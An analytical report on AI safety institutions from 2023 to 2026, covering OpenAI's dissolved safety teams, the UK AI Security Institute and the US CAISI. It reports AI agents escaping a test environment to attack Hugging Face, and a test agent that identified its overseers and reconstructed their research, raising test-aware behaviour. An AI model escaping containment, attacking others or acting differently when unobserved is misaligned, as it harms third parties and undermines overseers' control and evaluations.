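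OpenAI also folds non-safety teams into larger groups. Ryan reported in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the company broke up its robotics team in late 2026 and moved the staff into research and product groups, having concluded that its general-purpose models could run robots without a separate organization.

Superalignment studied systems that did not exist yet, but a feedback loop needs an existing model to test. Researchers assigned to the next release will mostly work on that release's problems. Holmes was open to the change but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Integration could well make current models safer and still end the long-term research OpenAI had created the team to do.

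### The teams that followed

OpenAI dissolved or reorganized several of its safety units, starting with Superalignment. The cases of Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness differ more than Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* suggests by listing all four as parts of one long dismantling.

AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the wider world were for AGI. It ended in October 2024, five months after Superalignment did.

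OpenAI's Mission Alignment team began in September 2024, when Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that it had made these reassignments (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*), so the account of the dissolution doesn't depend on unnamed sources.

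It is less clear that OpenAI lost any safety research as a result. Ropek described the team's job as making AI systems safe and trustworthy. But the website Ftrain quotes different wording from the same TechCrunch article that describes the job as explaining the company's mission to the public and to its own employees. Platformer's description is closer to the second version. If that is right, Mission Alignment was not a technical successor to Superalignment.

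Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is disputed. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed countermeasures. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, then added a company spokesperson's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

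The two accounts largely agree. Constantin notes that nobody disputes the division of work among senior staff in existing teams. The dispute is over whether those people still make up a team. Dylan Scandinaro, the former head of Preparedness, had joined from the rival company Anthropic only in February, and Adnkronos reports that he will now focus on AI systems that improve themselves. Without its own head, Preparedness looks more like a set of responsibilities than the unit it used to be, but nobody appears to have lost a job, and named people are responsible for the work.

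In July, OpenAI had also reorganized the level of management above. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. In a memo seen by WIRED, Chen explained that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, which increased the demands on safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research lead.

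Several other senior people left in the same months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names Achiam; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of AI safety teams. By then nobody who had led Superalignment or Mission Alignment was still at the company.

### How integration has worked

Integration did not stop safety researchers from leaving. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 remained of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety. He thought those who left were "individually giving up". The loss is serious, but the count is one critic's estimate and covers more people than Superalignment employed. The departures also began before the team was dissolved, so integration can't explain all of them.

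In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack came in the same month as the reorganization under Glaese, so it is poor evidence about that change, but OpenAI's response is more useful. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published that November, says the company paused some internal training and held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI also now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

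This is the best evidence in favour of integration, because concerns about safety delayed a major product. But the account is OpenAI's own, and much of what it describes came after the attack. David Robinson, a former safety employee who announced his departure in The Atlantic in October 2026, complained that the company fixes problems only when they emerge, according to the summary of his essay in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

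Integrated researchers also depend on the company's managers for their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that was investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them "for raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the results of OpenAI's internal investigation.

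In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak wrote that he feared OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR among four outside groups whose staff will assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. The firings may still have frightened remaining staff. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. A separate team like Superalignment would not have protected them, because its members were also OpenAI employees.

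### What carried over inside the company

OpenAI kept most of the team's members at first, but it lost both research leads, who knew best what the four-year plan required. The company still had a head of alignment in 2026, so it had not abandoned the subject, but it no longer had a team dedicated to solving superintelligence alignment by mid-2027.

In December 2023 OpenAI had also announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman AI. Grants it had already paid did not depend on the team, so that money was safer from the dissolution than money still in the company's own budget.

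Rules and committees have lasted longer than teams. After Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of Preparedness, OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete that he had helped prepare a successor to the company's framework for assessing dangerous models, and that it had placed all safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. Agarwal, who then chaired the committee, left the company in July 2026, but the committee was still part of OpenAI's review process that November, along with a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The wording of that process gives the committees less power than their titles suggest. Decisions about a model "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, a phrase that does not require anyone to consult it.

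By Kahn's account, OpenAI never turned its pledge into a dedicated reserve of compute, so there was none for another team to inherit. A figure of 20% reappeared in August 2026, when OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about that much to its use of compute, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That compute is for monitoring OpenAI's existing models, whereas the 2023 pledge was for research on controlling much more capable ones.

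## What changed when the UK institute was renamed

When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the staff stayed in the same department and kept most of their tasks. But "AI safety" had come to include the risk of people losing control of powerful AI systems, whereas "security" usually refers to threats from hackers, terrorists and hostile states. The new name therefore raised suspicion that ministers had dropped the concern about losing control, which would have changed the institute's purpose as well as its name.

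### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair that June. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. The name it received in February 2025 was its fourth in less than two years.

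The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". The taskforce already existed when they met in May 2023, but the meeting gave it access to models that it could not have bought. According to the Russian outlet ПульсХаб, in *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025), the three executives agreed to let government experts test their newest models before release. No other government had such an arrangement at the time.

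By January 2025 the staff had tested 16 models. They checked whether the models could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and whether developers might lose control of them. ПульсХаб also described two weaknesses that the renaming did not fix. The institute rarely published its results or revealed whether the developers had acted on them.

### What ministers dropped, added and kept

The UK government's founding paper of November 2023 set out four subjects for testing: capabilities that people could misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems themselves, and loss of control. Effects on society included bias, manipulation and harm to privacy. The government took bias off the agenda in February 2025.

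Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented the new name as a clarification. In a written statement on 24 February, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), he said it better reflected the priorities the team "have always focussed on", and that their work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. That is probably a fair description of how the staff spent their time, but bias had been part of the original plan.

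The main additions concerned crime and defence. The criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Staff would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organization, on scientific capabilities with both civilian and military uses. Some of this cooperation evidently predated the announcement, since Hogarth, who still chaired the institute, spoke of a "deepening partnership with the national security community".

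Another of Kyle's new instructions to the institute got less attention. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download an open model, so the institute needed no permission to test one. It still needed the developer's consent to test closed models, which run only on the developer's computers.

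The February release did not mention loss of control. Its examples were weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, all of which involve people misusing AI. But on the same day Kyle said, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". Ten days later, in both the letter and the written statement, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". The omission shows how the government wanted to present the institute to the public, but it is poor evidence of what ministers had asked the staff to do.

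| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Tests of frontier models | Tests continue, with a larger role for defence and security bodies |
| Loss of human control | Part of the testing plan | Still a research subject, though missing from the press release |
| Bias | Part of the plan, under effects on society | Outside the institute's focus |
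| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No dedicated team | A criminal misuse team, with the Home Office |
| Choice of models | Included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models | Models from any country, open or closed |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### Kyle's reasons

In Munich, Kyle mainly argued that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its staff were scientists and "not politicians – nor should they be", so they should not decide what counts as bias. He also tied the change to economic growth, because businesses would use AI only if they trusted it. In his letter to Onwurah, he added that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months.

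The point about politicians has some force, because people disagree about what a fair answer to a political question looks like, and a government laboratory that ruled on it would soon be in trouble. But much research on bias is less contentious. For example, staff could test whether a model rates identical job applications differently when the applicant's name changes, and leave ministers to decide what to do about the results. Choosing to study fraud but not discrimination is also a political decision, although in this case a minister made it.

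Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely. As he described them, neither programme tests frontier models before release. So the department still supported research on bias, but without the institute's access to unreleased models, which nobody else in government could easily replace.

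The February release also revealed a conflict of interest in the department that hosts the institute. It announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services, and the government said it wanted similar deals with other leading AI companies. The department also employs the people who look for dangerous flaws in those companies' models. There is no sign that the partnership altered a test result, but a department that wants a deal with a company has a reason to prefer findings that do not embarrass it.

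### The work after the renaming

Research on loss of control did not dwindle after the institute was renamed in February 2025, which suggests that the government had not abandoned safety. In a research agenda published after the renaming, the AI Security Institute described itself as the world's largest government team "dedicated to AI safety and security research". That is only its own description, but in July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on alignment.

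Testing continued too. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). If that count is comparable with ПульсХаб's 16, the staff tested at least 14 more models in the eleven months after January 2025, a slightly faster pace than before. Publishing the report also partly addressed the complaint about secrecy, but its results are combined, so they show the direction of AI progress better than the performance of any particular company's model.

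In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published its evaluation of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which did much better than earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks. The results quickly reached ministers, who wrote an open letter urging company boards to take responsibility for cyber defence, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, whose headline still used the institute's old name.

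Two other projects from the same month fit the old name better than the new one. One team developed methods for finding out when and why models act against their users' intentions. Another put an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, inside a sealed test environment and tested what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of their research. This matters for control because an agent that knows it is being tested could behave differently once the test is over.

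The institute released its most durable product, Inspect, in May 2024, before the renaming. Inspect is free, open-source software for testing AI models. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to a model and a rule for scoring the answers, and Inspect runs the test and records each step. If two laboratories use the same three components, they can compare their results or find out why they differ. Companies and other governments had adopted Inspect by January 2025, according to ПульсХаб. Because anyone may copy and modify the software, copies already in use would remain available after a change of mandate, though someone would still have to write updates.

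### Leaders and staff

Sunak lost office in July 2024, when Keir Starmer's Labour government replaced his Conservative one. By December 2025, Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, and in July 2026 Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister. The institute kept its main line of work through all these changes, although nobody who had announced its creation or its new name was still in charge of it.

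The institute's own leadership changed almost as often. Adam Beaumont served only as interim director, and by November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Jade Leung provided more continuity and was still chief technology officer in May 2026.

Officials tend to describe the rest of the staff in superlatives. Kyle said in Munich that Britain had built the largest government team in the world for understanding AI's capabilities and risks. In September 2026 a Cabinet Office spokesperson called the institute the "best-funded, best-resourced" of its kind, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. These claims don't help in judging turnover, because a team can remain the largest in the world while half its members leave.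 Annual figures for arrivals and departures would be more useful.

### The money

The institute's budget is about £66 million a year. This roughly fits the Associated Press comparison with the American institute, which WSOC-TV repeated in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Several larger figures also circulate, but they measure different things.

| Amount | When | What it covers |
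|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 2023 | Start-up money for the taskforce and then the institute |
| About £66 million | Each year | The institute's budget |
| £240 million | Reported in 2025 | The institute, apparently over several years |
| £200 million | Last Spending Review | Frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection of public services |
| £120 million | Announced in October 2026 | Further money for the institute |
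| £500 million | Budget of autumn 2026 | The same broad purposes as the £200 million |

The one-off sums add up to £1.16 billion, which is far too high for the institute. The £100 million the government announced for the taskforce is the same money that later accounts credit to the institute, so it belongs in the total only once. The £240 million would last about three years and eight months at £66 million a year, so it probably includes the annual budgets for that period rather than adding to them.

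*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives the £200 million and £500 million figures. Both sums also pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The £500 million may include the £120 million announced shortly before, but the office gave no breakdown. It's also unclear how the £200 million relates to the £240 million, since the smaller sum supposedly covers more purposes. The annual budget is the safest figure for comparisons, at least until the government says how much of the new money the institute will get.

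### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the directors sent Burnham a four-page letter about the use of AI to build more advanced AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, explains the subject. Companies already use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. This research produces more capable AI, which can then do more of the research. The process would be called "recursive self-improvement" if no human needed to intervene.

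The directors told Burnham that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

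The argument holds even without full automation. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, AI systems may soon produce more code and run more experiments than people can check, and companies would then have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems. Any errors those systems missed could affect the development of the next models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments might not learn what the models can do until long after companies have begun to rely on them.

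Most of the evidence came from the companies. Anthropic reported that its models led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, with people supervising. OpenAI reported that each of its researchers directed an average of almost six eight-hour days of AI agents' work every day, up from half a day at the start of the year. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), the letter also cited an estimate by the nonprofit METR that models were improving about twice as fast as a result.

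A day of agent work is not necessarily equivalent to a day of human work, and "leading" a task is a matter of judgement. The directors admitted that many of the figures were developers' own assessments. They also listed things that might slow progress, including shortages of computing power and training data, and AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. So the letter is good evidence of what the government's experts feared, but weaker evidence of how fast the danger was approaching.

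Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and on 30 November he quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The proposed compact's four aims are human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping the technology away from people who would misuse it. He also gave the institute the new task of publishing details of international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

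It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. The previous week, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The letter probably gave an official basis to a campaign he was already preparing.

His announcements did not require developers to do anything. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. According to Inc. Russia, the standards the institute was drafting would be voluntary. Other G20 governments would have to agree to the compact, and in September President Trump, whose country is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, had dismissed the need for international guardrails.

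### Did the new name protect the work?

The new name may have protected the old work by making it easier to defend politically. The timing fits this explanation, because Kyle announced the change just after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Ten months later, campaigners were still urging Starmer to resist American pressure against strict regulation, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Kyle used his Munich speech to "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists", but he also said that the staff would keep studying loss of control. He may have wanted to keep the research while avoiding an argument about it.

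The institute kept working on loss of control through 2025, so growing alarm about AI in 2026 can't have brought it back to a subject it had dropped. Kyle mentioned loss of control in February 2025, the institute began funding alignment research that July, and its evaluations ran through the year.

The alarm gave the work a larger audience and probably more money. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it put the doubling time at less than five months. Results like these gave ministers reasons to listen that they had lacked a year earlier.

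It is much harder to show that the new name protected anything. That would require evidence that ministers would have cut or redirected the institute if it had kept "safety" in its name, and their public statements from February 2025 contain no hint of this. The work may have continued simply because Kyle left it in the mandate and the staff kept doing it. On present evidence, the charge that the government abandoned safety is wrong about loss of control and largely right about bias.

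### Voluntary access and dependence on ministers

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By December 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) criticised the delay, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and argued that the institute was well placed to enforce it. More than 100 parliamentarians also called for binding rules in December, while the department maintained that its existing framework could keep pace with the technology.

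If the institute became a regulator, companies might share less with it. They now let its staff test unreleased models partly because the staff cannot block a release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. But the November letter showed a weakness in the voluntary arrangement. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, testing before public release comes too late, and the institute has to rely on what the companies choose to report. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would address the problem better than another request, although some companies might respond by withholding products from British users.

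Ministers can change what the institute works on without a vote in Parliament, because it is part of a government department and was not set up by statute. Kyle removed bias from its work this way, and a later minister could do the same with research on loss of control.

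## The US institute's mandate, leaders and freedom to publish

The British government changed its institute's name and part of its agenda, then mostly let the staff continue their work. American officials went further between January 2025 and November 2026. Without needing a vote in Congress, they rewrote the US institute's mandate, changed its name twice, removed a director in his first week and stopped the staff from publishing test results.

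### From Biden's order to Lutnick's statement

President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. The Commerce Department created the institute at his direction the next month (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Its job was to create measures that businesses could use to test AI systems before launching them, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

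Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute continued to operate. Revoking an executive order cancels the president's instructions to departments but does not by itself close a body that a department has already set up, so the institute's future depended on what the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to do with it. The institute kept its old name for more than four months after the revocation, but its priorities changed sooner. Capacity Media cites a WIRED report from early 2025 that staff had been told to focus on reducing ideological bias in the systems they evaluated, and to test tools that might "expand America's global AI position".

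Before it was renamed, the institute stated its purpose most clearly in its strategic vision of May 2024, which covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In a statement in June 2025, Lutnick then set out six tasks for the renamed center, CAISI.

| Subject | Under Biden | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons |
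| Tests | Voluntary, before release | Voluntary and unclassified |
| Standards | Guidelines for tests and transparency reports | Guidelines, help with voluntary industry standards, and "US dominance" of international ones |
| Foreign AI systems | No separate task | Assessments of adversaries' models, including hidden backdoors |
| Foreign governments | Cooperation with other national safety institutes | Resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology |

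Individual rights disappeared from the list, much as bias did in Britain. The word "demonstrable" may matter more for research on advanced AI. Testers can demonstrate that a model helps with hacking by giving it a system to hack, but in 2025 they had no comparable way to demonstrate that people might lose control of a future model. A strict reading of the clause would have kept staff from working on that risk. But the words "such as" leave the list of risks open, and after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a director could easily have argued that loss of control was demonstrable too.

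The institute's role in standards changed least. Under Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models and follow the administration's guidelines, according to ABC News. The institute never had the power to limit anyone, although Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The center's new tasks kept the voluntary approach and included working with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which also develops standards.

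The institute's stance towards other governments changed most. In November 2024 it had hosted the first meeting of an international network of government safety institutes that wanted to test models in compatible ways. Under the new mandate, its staff might compare testing methods with a foreign institute while having to argue against the rules that country's government wanted to base on those tests.

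CAISI did some of its most visible work under the two clauses on foreign systems. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. But the US Department of Commerce didn't include publication among the six tasks. The center could evaluate models and advise other agencies without publishing any results and still be within its mandate, and roughly that happened a month after the V4 Pro evaluation.

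### The directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. Fourteen months later the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the institute, but he lasted only four days in the job.

The Washington Post reported that Burns started on a Monday in April 2026 and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the story at length. The Post's anonymous sources said that officials objected to his time at Anthropic, and one said that some senior people at the White House had not known about his selection in advance. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth,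 had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

The Commerce Department gave a gentler account. An official told Mitchell that the department had thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but had decided to "move in a different direction". By this account, Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Mitchell's article originally reported that Burns would leave CAISI, and its later correction is consistent with the department's suggestion that he had never fully joined.

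The accounts differ on whether Burns had begun work and, more importantly, on who decided to replace him. The Post's account is more convincing. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the White House had asked Burns to resign, and that some officials linked the request to the feud with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration with no obvious reason to embarrass it, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. He thought it obvious that Burns had lost the job over Anthropic, and called the decision a "dumb but predictable own goal". The Commerce Department gave no reason. Its statement could be literally true even if the White House had told it to select somebody else.

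The episode probably made the post harder to fill. People who know how to test the most advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them, and candidates with that background now had to wonder whether a political dispute would end the job in its first week.

Fall resigned in July after three months. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reports that the department gave no reason, while Axios' *Scoop* quotes a Commerce official saying the appointment "was always intended to be temporary". That is hard to reconcile with the April announcement. A spokesman then presented Fall as the next director and praised his "scientific leadership" without mentioning a time limit. If the official was right, the department had replaced its chosen director with a temporary one, which makes the sudden change in April look less like an ordinary choice between candidates.

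Arvind Raman became acting director while remaining head of NIST, a job he had held for only three weeks. Before that he had been an engineering professor and dean at Purdue University. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". Nearly sixteen weeks later, in November, it still hadn't named one. An acting head who also runs the parent agency can keep a small center operating, but he has less time than a full-time director to defend it in disputes with the White House.

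### The order of June 2026 and the halt

CAISI lost control of its public announcements before it lost the right to publish results. In May 2026 it announced that it would test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI. White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI security, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

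Trump signed the order on 2 June. A week later, the Journal cited anonymous sources in reporting that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. A White House spokeswoman did not deny the instruction in the remarks the Journal quoted. She said that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing "excellent work".

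The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), never mentions CAISI and contains no instruction to stop publishing. It sets up a separate testing process. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or support cyber operations. They also had to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out any compulsory licence.

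The Commerce Department has only a consultative role in this process, through the director of NIST, and even that was added late. The May draft's chain of consultation did not include the Commerce Secretary, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The draft also gave the government 90 days of access, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

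Lutnick's mandate had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations, with cybersecurity first among its examples. The new order kept that clause but had the NSA, an intelligence agency, make the most consequential judgement about cyber capabilities in secret. The two arrangements could conflict. If the NSA classified its finding that a model was good at breaking into banks, a public CAISI report with similar results would reveal much of what the NSA wanted to protect.

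That would be a respectable reason for delaying some reports, but it would not explain a general halt, because the classified process covers cyber capabilities and CAISI also works on biological and chemical risks. The Journal's sources suggested a less respectable motive. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. These officials also resented an order that, in their view, gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. Both explanations could be true, and no public document shows how much each mattered.

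The Journal described the pause as temporary, and the 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 8 November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. CAISI's staff had continued to evaluate models for use inside the government, but outsiders no longer had access to the results.

The halt may not have been complete. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, written in July, mentions a published CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but doesn't date it. If the assessment appeared after early June, officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, whose weaknesses the administration had reason to advertise. Guidance was apparently exempt too, since the center published a document on incident preparation in November.

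### Questions from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within three weeks of the Journal's report. His letter of 26 June went to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported the administration's plans to protect critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise. He argued for publication mostly on grounds of competition. He wrote that open results help American researchers and developers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked the two officials to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible".

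This was a modest request from a member of the president's party, and the phrase "to the extent possible" gave the White House wide discretion. Neither Cairncross nor Kratsios appears to have answered it publicly. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, so other members evidently raised the subject after Budd, but no public reply to them has emerged either. In the House, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted Congress to make the center a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk.

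Requests under the Freedom of Information Act have had little more success. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It refused in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. Outsiders therefore lack both CAISI's test results and a full account of the system that has taken over part of its work.

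### Testing without much influence

Secret advice can still matter if the people making decisions use it. The best test of this came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, for nearly three weeks on national-security grounds. CAISI is part of that department and has staff who know how to examine such models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Fall received a briefing on the technical capabilities involved and that his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline.

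Those tests apparently had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department formally imposed the restrictions, seems to have had less influence than some of the others. No one in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

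Other documents from that summer also left the center out. The section on AI threats in a national-security memo from early June mentioned security officials but not CAISI. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, and named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI.

OpenAI called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities, and the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the center's ability to run sophisticated tests. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to support it, since a civilian body that tests models under voluntary agreements is easier for a developer to deal with than an intelligence agency whose findings might delay a launch. Still, the company's request for more government testing by CAISI is some evidence that staff there had earned a good reputation.

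CAISI's rivals did not form a stable alliance either. The Journal described the June order as a win for both Cairncross and Bessent, but nine days later Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a clash between them. By then Sacks had left his White House post for an advisory council, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. A testing center without a strong director would have struggled to find a lasting patron among them.

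### CAISSI and the White House

The second name change came with much less explanation than the first. Trump issued an order on the term "Super Intelligence" on 29 September. By the next day, NIST's general page on AI, created in 2017, was titled *Super intelligence* (2017). By mid-October, CAISI had become CAISSI.

The new reporting arrangement matters more. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the AP did not identify. This may be the plan CNA relayed in October, to bring three senior officials into the White House, or a looser version of it. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center, so the account depends on two anonymous sources who no longer worked for the government.

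Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter, which calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He said this came at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

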